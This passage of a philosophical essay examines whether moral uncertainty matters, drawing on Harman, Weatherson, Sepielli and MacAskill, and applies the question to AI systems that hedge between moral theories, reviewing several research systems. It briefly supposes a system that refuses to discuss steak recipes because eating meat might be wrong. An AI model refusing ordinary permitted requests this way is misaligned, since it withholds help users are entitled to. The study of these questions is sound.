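Harman claims that Bob should teach Sue even when we take all his beliefs into account, including his moral ones. An Uncertaintist might reply that there is no real disagreement, because Bob should teach Sue relative to his non-moral beliefs and refuse relative to all his beliefs. Harman rejects the second part of this reply. She compares Bob to Mary, who mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one and sees that it leads to some conclusion P, which her evidence does not support. Harman thinks that Mary should not believe P, even though she is confident in the method.

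Harman grants that if Bob were guided only by his moral credences, he should refuse, but she finds this uninteresting. In a parallel case, Nora knows that scientists agree that the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it isn't. If Nora were guided only by what Tom says, she should believe Tom, but nobody thinks we learn anything important from this about what Nora should believe. Harman writes in *Moral Ignorance and Moral Uncertainty*, a summary of her work, that there is "no interesting question" about how moral credences should guide a person in doubt.

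Mary is certain of her method, however, and the dispute is about people in doubt. Harman also discusses George, who has reasoned well to a conclusion. Someone he respects tells him that this kind of reasoning is bad, and George gives this claim a credence of 10 per cent. It seems that he should now be a little less confident in his conclusion, even though his reasoning was good. Harman finds this plausible but says that belief and action may work differently. George is more like Susan than Mary is, so the comparison with belief supports Harman less than it first seems to.

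Sepielli agrees that Nora's "should" is uninteresting, but he thinks a "should" based on the probabilities of moral views is useful. Someone who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only choose what seems to be her best attempt at it. She cannot use actualism to identify that attempt, because under actualism the answer depends on the moral truth she is unsure about. Sepielli suspects that when the stakes are high enough, even people who deny that moral uncertainty matters weigh the chances that various moral views are right.

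Sepielli therefore distinguishes two kinds of subjective rightness. One depends, as Harman says, on the true moral theory and the probabilities of the facts, and the other depends on the probabilities of moral theories. Similarly, he thinks believing P is irrational relative to Mary's evidence but rational relative to her belief about what the evidence supports, and that no overall verdict combines the two.

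MacAskill and colleagues also judge people in two ways, from the outside and from the inside. When Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, he does well from the outside, because he acts out of compassion and cares about what really matters, but badly from the inside, because his concerns do not fit his moral beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues see no need to choose between these assessments. If an evil demon deceives someone about everything, we can likewise praise how she organises her beliefs while admitting that they are false.

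Both assessments are reasonable, but Huck still has to decide whether to help Jim. Most of us would want him to help, even though doing so conflicts with his beliefs. The assessment from the inside is more useful in cases like Susan's, where the person has tried to find the right answer and cannot.

Geyer thinks rules for moral doubt tell people what is rational, not what is moral. If so, Harman's first premise fails, since an act can be rational without being free from moral blame. Harman had argued that Uncertaintists mean something stronger, because they would want even a person who cares nothing about morality to be cautious. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person who takes a grave moral risk does what a conscientious and rational person with the same credences would not do, and that this is a moral criticism that applies whether or not she cares about morality. Hicks, in *Non-Ideal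 Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, also treats the matter as moral. She argues that people morally ought to do only what they are able to do as agents, and that doubt limits what morality requires of them while giving them new moral reasons.

### Doubts about the rules for doubt

Many people find hedging attractive because "do what is in fact right" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what is right. Weatherson, who draws on Harman here, replies that people can also doubt the rules for hedging. In his example, an agent has credence 0.5 in theory X, 0.1 in theory Y and 0.4 in theory Z. The right option is A, but she thinks A would be horrible, which leaves three others. A score of 0 means an option is permissible, and a negative score means it is wrong.

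| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Probability of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

Weatherson's text gives an expected value of −2 for D, but his own figures give −1, and the ranking is the same either way.

The agent reads Lockhart, who, as Weatherson presents him, would have her choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. She then reads Sepielli, who would have her choose the option with the highest expected value, which is D. Unable to decide between them, she resolves to avoid any option that a plausible rule ranks last. That excludes B and D, so she chooses C, which neither philosopher recommends. Weatherson concludes that any theory imposes a standard that some people will sincerely reject, so "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist".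 He prefers a standard about what is valuable in the world to a technical one about how to handle uncertainty.

Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts such higher-level doubt among the three most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt. MacAskill and colleagues think that it is less threatening than it looks. Even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once, just as any ticket in a raffle might win but they cannot all win. Human minds are also limited, and it is already hard to say what doubt at the fourth level would amount to. MacAskill and colleagues therefore suggest a layered rule:

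- If you are not uncertain which moral theory is right, follow that theory.
- If you are, but you are not uncertain how to deal with moral doubt, follow your rule for moral doubt.
- If you are uncertain about that as well, go up another level, and continue until you reach a level at which you are not uncertain.

Weatherson's agent would stop at the third level and choose C. People can also stop at a level because they have never thought about it. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their rule gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level.

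Sepielli adds that a person may become sure what to do without becoming sure which rule is correct. Suppose that following the most probable theory favours act A and hedging favours act B, and that each rule scores its preferred act 10 and the other −10. If she has credence 0.8 in hedging and 0.2 in the other rule, she can apply either rule to the choice between them and arrive at B. Hedging is the more probable rule, and it favours B. Hedging between the two rules also favours B, which scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, against −6 for A. Sepielli concedes that such agreement becomes harder to reach as people distinguish more options and more theories.

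MacAskill and colleagues accept Weatherson's basic point. Their layered rule applies even to people who doubt it, and so would the rule "deal with moral doubt however you see fit". Any such rule imposes a standard that a person may reject. This is a problem for anyone who recommends hedging because people can be guided only by standards they accept. But moral doubt could still matter, since a hedging rule might be one of the standards that apply to people whether they accept them or not. Doubt about rules also arises for factual risk. Carla might be unsure how to weigh a small chance of poisoning people, and Weatherson would presumably still say that she should leave out the syrup.

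### Paying for moral evidence

Externalists find it harder to explain why Susan should buy the $5 letter in which her future self would tell her how much chimpanzees matter. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that she will forget the episode afterwards, so the letter can't help with later decisions. The expected-choiceworthiness rule easily explains why she should buy it. Without the letter, her best option is to split the drug, which scores 73.5. If the letter were sure to settle the question, she would have an equal chance of treating the human, which would score 50, or the chimpanzee, which would score 100, for an average of 75. The letter is therefore worth up to 1.5 units to her.

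An Actualist can explain in the same way why a doctor should pay for a blood test when she doesn't know which disease her patient has. But Susan already knows the medical facts, so this doesn't explain why she should buy the letter. An externalist could say that she should buy it because she would otherwise split the drug, which is wrong on both views. The letter would then only prevent a mistake that the externalist already thinks she should not make.

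Weatherson comes closest to an answer when he describes moral reflection as a way of reconciling our values, although he counts this among his least developed replies. Susan might want the letter because she cares about both patients and wants to know how to balance their interests. That is a respectable motive for reading it, but it doesn't explain why she ought to pay for it.

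## What the denial implies for a hedging procedure in AI

Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* and Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* are about people and don't mention AI, so we can only infer what their view implies for a system that hedges between moral theories.

What the system should do, what its designers should do, and whether hedging would improve the results are three separate questions. An externalist thinks the system should do what the true moral theory requires, given the system's factual information. She thinks the designers should build whatever system is actually best, given their factual beliefs, regardless of their moral doubts. But she can still expect a hedging system to do less harm than one built by people with mistaken convictions.

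### A thousand decisions

Suppose that a system's designers have credence 0.6 in theory T1 and 0.4 in theory T2, and that the theories share a scale. The system will face 1,000 identical choices between options P and Q.

| Option | Score on T1 (0.6) | Score on T2 (0.4) | Expected score | Total if T1 is true | Total if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | −20 | −2 | 10,000 | −20,000 |
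| Q | 9 | 8 | 8.6 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

The expected-choiceworthiness rule selects Q unless the designers are at least about 97 per cent sure of T1. Always choosing Q loses 1,000 units if T1 is true and saves 28,000 if T2 is true.

Moral and factual doubt differ when a decision is repeated. Suppose that P were a drug and that each of 1,000 patients had an independent 40 per cent chance of reacting badly to it. The total for P would then be close to −2,000. But if T1 is true in one decision, it is true in all of them, so the total is either 10,000 or −20,000. The designers therefore can't defend hedging as an insurer would, on the grounds that gains and losses average out over many cases. They have to argue that it is reasonable to give up 1,000 units to avoid a 40 per cent chance of losing 28,000.

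An externalist can rank these results, with P better if T1 is true and Q better if T2 is true. But the designers have to install something, and she gives them no way to get from their doubts to a choice. Weatherson would not count this as a problem only for his view, since he thinks every theory imposes standards that some people sincerely reject.

Hedging is also harder than the table suggests, because someone has to set an exchange rate between units on T1 and units on T2, and the designers' credences don't supply one. If a unit on T2 were worth less than about a nineteenth of a unit on T1, the rule would favour P. The labels also leave out what P does. If T2 scores P at −20 because P deceives patients, and deceiving them is in fact wrong, Harman would say that the designers already know what counts against P, namely that it deceives patients.

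### Motives, blame and the regress

Weatherson's fetishism argument is hard to apply to a machine, because a program can multiply scores by credences without having any motive. If some AI systems have something like motives, designers could still train a system to care directly about people's health and safety and use the hedging rule only when theories conflict. The argument might instead apply to designers who install the rule because they want to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. But they may install it because they are worried about the people the system could hurt.

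Harman's argument about blame is easier to apply to AI, with the designers in the wrongdoer's place. If sincere conviction does not excuse Max, the Mafia killer, it would not excuse designers who were certain of T1, knew what P does to people, and installed it when T2 was true. Following a respectable hedging rule would not excuse designers either, if it led them to do wrong.

Unlike Max, who knows he is killing innocent people, the designers of a general-purpose system cannot foresee most of its decisions. On Harman's account, this factual ignorance can excuse them. It excuses them less if they knew there was a serious risk, as Barbara knew there might be a cleaner behind the targets.

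In practice, the regress of doubts about rules stops at whatever rule the designers put at the top of the program. That doesn't show they chose the right one. The layered rule that MacAskill and colleagues suggest relies partly on the limits of human minds to end the regress. A machine might be able to represent many more levels, so designers who used that rule would need to choose a stopping point themselves.

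### Robinson's AI Decider

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Pamela Robinson (2023) imagines an "AI Decider", an all-purpose system whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways. She asks how it should decide when those people disagree about morality. She assumes only that its decisions can be better or worse and that this matters to how we evaluate its design, not that the system has obligations.

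Other disagreements are easier to handle. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, the system can treat their opinions as evidence. If one wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, so it should look for a fair compromise. Robinson thinks moral disagreement is harder because people have proposed three kinds of solution to it:

- A moral solution applies a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignores who believes what. The principles might be ones that people already share, such as human rights, or ones they would choose if they didn't know their own position in society.
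- A compromise solution combines people's judgements, for example by voting. One group of researchers used people's moral judgements in this way to improve an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients.
- An epistemic solution treats people's judgements as evidence of the moral truth. The system might use them to set its credences in moral theories and then hedge.

The simplest moral solution is to apply the true theory, which externalism seems to recommend. Robinson observes that anyone who tried this would be applying the theory they *thought* was true, and that it is hard to find anyone who recommends doing that. In the example, designers trying to follow the true theory would probably choose T1, which they find more likely, and install P, as My Favourite Theory also recommends. If T2 is true, an externalist will condemn the result, but she gave the designers no instruction that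 would have led them to avoid it.

Designers build their moral mistakes into every decision the system makes, while a person who is wrong about eating meat acts on her mistake only at her own meals. An externalist could reply that ordinary people are in the same position as designers when they try to do what is right, but this difference in scale weakens the comparison.

Designers who use a hedging procedure still have to rely on their own judgement. Robinson imagines that people disagree about whether the law should require seat belts, and also about how to settle such disagreements. The AI Decider could treat their views about methods as evidence, hedge between the methods, and conclude that it should combine people's opinions on seat belts, which might lead to a small fine for not wearing one. However many layers of hedging the system uses, it has to start with some rule, and its designers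 have to choose that rule without certainty or full agreement. Robinson calls such decisions "morally risky design choices".

Robinson thinks the system should decide in whatever way best minimises moral risk, by which she means the chance of making a moral mistake and what that mistake would put at risk. This does not automatically favour hedging, because a hedging system depends on how it gathers moral evidence, and we may be less sure how to do that than we are about the moral questions themselves. She thinks a system that consulted moral philosophers about free healthcare might be less risky than one that inferred people's preferences from their Amazon purchases. With better information about preferences, the reverse might be true.

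Weatherson and Harman cannot accept this answer, because minimising moral risk is a way of responding to moral doubt. Robinson assumes that designers should care about the chance of moral error, which is the point in dispute. But she also suggests that a machine might need to be morally uncertain even if people do not, because it learns about morality only indirectly, from what people tell it. This suggestion is easier for an externalist to accept, provided the people it learns from are mostly right.

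### Designers as office-holders

Unlike Martha, who is choosing her own dinner, designers make choices for other people. Weatherson discusses such a case from the philosopher D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can pursue some research by plan A or plan B, and plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A is a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A. Moller takes this to show that ignoring moral risk can be very wrong.

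Weatherson agrees that Frank probably acts badly, but gives other reasons. As a dean, Frank has a duty to reflect his school's policies and viewpoints, so he should consider the committee's report whatever he thinks of moral risk. The four members may also know something about plan A's effects that Frank does not, in which case he is taking a factual risk. Weatherson then changes the case so that everyone agrees on the facts, and the four object only because they are Kantians and plan A violates Kant's categorical imperative. He thinks this objection should not matter to Frank "one whit".

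Designers at an AI company are more like Frank than like Martha. They act for an organisation, and their decisions affect many people who had no part in choosing them. An externalist can therefore say that designers should consult others and take objections seriously, without giving any weight to moral doubt as such. She could even favour a compromise, if fairness to the people affected in fact matters morally. It is less clear that she can dismiss the Kantians. If Frank must reflect the viewpoints of his school, it is hard to see why that duty should lapse when a viewpoint is purely philosophical.

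Designers also resemble Weatherson's legislator, who risks restricting people's liberty without sufficient reason by banning meat. A system that refused to discuss steak recipes because eating meat might be wrong would interfere with its users too, though less. Designers therefore seldom have an option that is safe on every view, so the "Might" Argument is of little help to them. The expected-choiceworthiness rule is less affected, because designers can use it to weigh the risk of interfering against the risk of doing nothing.

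### What an externalist could build

An externalist could give the system concern for specific goods, such as people's lives, their health and promises made to them. The system would hedge against factual risks to those goods, as Carla should by leaving out the syrup. Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free-riding, so the system could also give weight to the chance that an act is cruel or unfair. In many practical cases, it would then behave much like a system that hedges between moral theories.

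The system could also take moral advice from people, and an adviser's moral doubt can matter as evidence about the facts. In Harman's example, Betsy can press a red button but doesn't know what it does. An adviser tells her only that he is 90 per cent sure that pressing it is required but that failing to press it would not be gravely wrong, and that he is 10 per cent sure that pressing it is gravely wrong. Betsy knows that she and the adviser both have sound moral views. She can infer that the button has about a 10 per cent chance of doing something like killing or seriously injuring an innocent person, so she should not press it.

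Harman contrasts Betsy with Ben, who gets the same advice about a button that will send a bill to a state governor. The bill either provides hurricane aid or allows gay marriage, which Ben and his adviser both mistakenly believe is gravely wrong. Ben has the same moral credences as Betsy, but Harman thinks he should press the button, because both bills are good.

For an AI system, this supports a limited form of deference. If a user objects to deleting some files, the system should consider that the files may be the only copies. But a system that already knew all the relevant facts would learn nothing from a purely moral objection, so it would have no reason of this kind to stop. Its designers would also have to rely on their own moral views to decide which advisers were like Betsy's and which were like Ben's. They would have the same problem in choosing the list of goods. If they left out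 animals, the system would not take Martha's cow into account.

### Hedging in existing systems

Researchers have been building systems that hedge for some years. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in simple environments to act on credences in several ethical theories, and found that this could curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following just one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by how much stakeholders believe them and gives higher-ranked theories priority. If T1 ranked first, this planner would choose P, no matter how bad P was according to T2. One prompt in *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, has a language model choose its own approach to moral doubt. The options include following the most probable theory, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful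 outcome.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting credences to the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that could treat dozens of people. The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on the blockade lasting, which the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict reliably. They therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

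This can have odd results. Suppose one theory scores two options at 10 and 9, another scores them at 2 and 1, and each theory has credence 0.5. The first option wins by 6 to 5. If the context reduces the credence in the first theory to 0.1 for the first option only, that option's score falls to 2.8 and it loses to the second, although both theories prefer it. Szabo and Modgil accept such reversals as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which combining figures reverses a pattern that holds in each group. An externalist has a simpler remedy: the robot can treat the unreliable forecast as a reason to doubt that the blockade will last, and hedge over that without changing its confidence in utilitarianism.

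Another proposal is a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral theories debate and then vote. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler suggest using AI models as delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The debate itself may change the outcome. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical language models were more willing to approve violations of moral norms than a single copy was. A parliament might behave differently because its delegates, unlike those models, would represent different theories, but its designers would need to check that the result reflected the theories' weights.

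In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) come close to giving a language model credences. They assigned weights, which they call preferences, to utilitarianism and deontology, and tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024 on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They measured how likely each model was to generate a statement that it was reasoning from a utilitarian perspective.

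Stating the weights in the prompt worked badly. Llama's average probability of choosing the utilitarian label was about 76 per cent when the utilitarian weight was 60 per cent, and about 10 per cent when the weight was 40 per cent. For Vicuna, another model, the averages were about 99 and 75 per cent. When Yuan and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity instead, Llama's averages were about 62 and 41 per cent.

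Even perfect control of this kind would not be hedging. A system that followed T1 in 60 per cent of the 1,000 decisions and T2 in the rest would choose P 600 times and Q 400 times. It would score 9,600 if T1 were true and −8,800 if T2 were true, for an expected total of 2,240. The hedging rule would always choose Q, for an expected total of 8,600, because it takes account of how much is at stake in each decision.

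Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) studied behaviour more directly in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. They trained an agent to do a simple task, then trained it further on ratings from a language model that judged each action from five moral perspectives. In one task, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should comfort five crying babies without waking six sleeping ones. In the other, a driver should avoid collisions, stay in lane and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic.

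Dubey and colleagues combined the ratings with a formula that gives less weight to perspectives that conflict with the others. On most of the moral goals, this did better than a majority vote, an average, or taking the highest rating for each action. But the formula could also discount a lone perspective under which an action was an atrocity, the kind of warning that carries weight under the expected-choiceworthiness rule. Some of the agent's failures were not moral errors. For example, the language model sometimes recognised that there was a sleeping baby to the right and that waking it would be wrong, but still sent the robot right because the milk was there.

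The experiment gives some evidence that combining moral perspectives can improve results, but only because Dubey and colleagues had decided in advance that comforting babies and rescuing grandmothers was good. To test in the same way whether always choosing Q gives better results than always choosing P, the designers would first have to know whether T1 or T2 was true.
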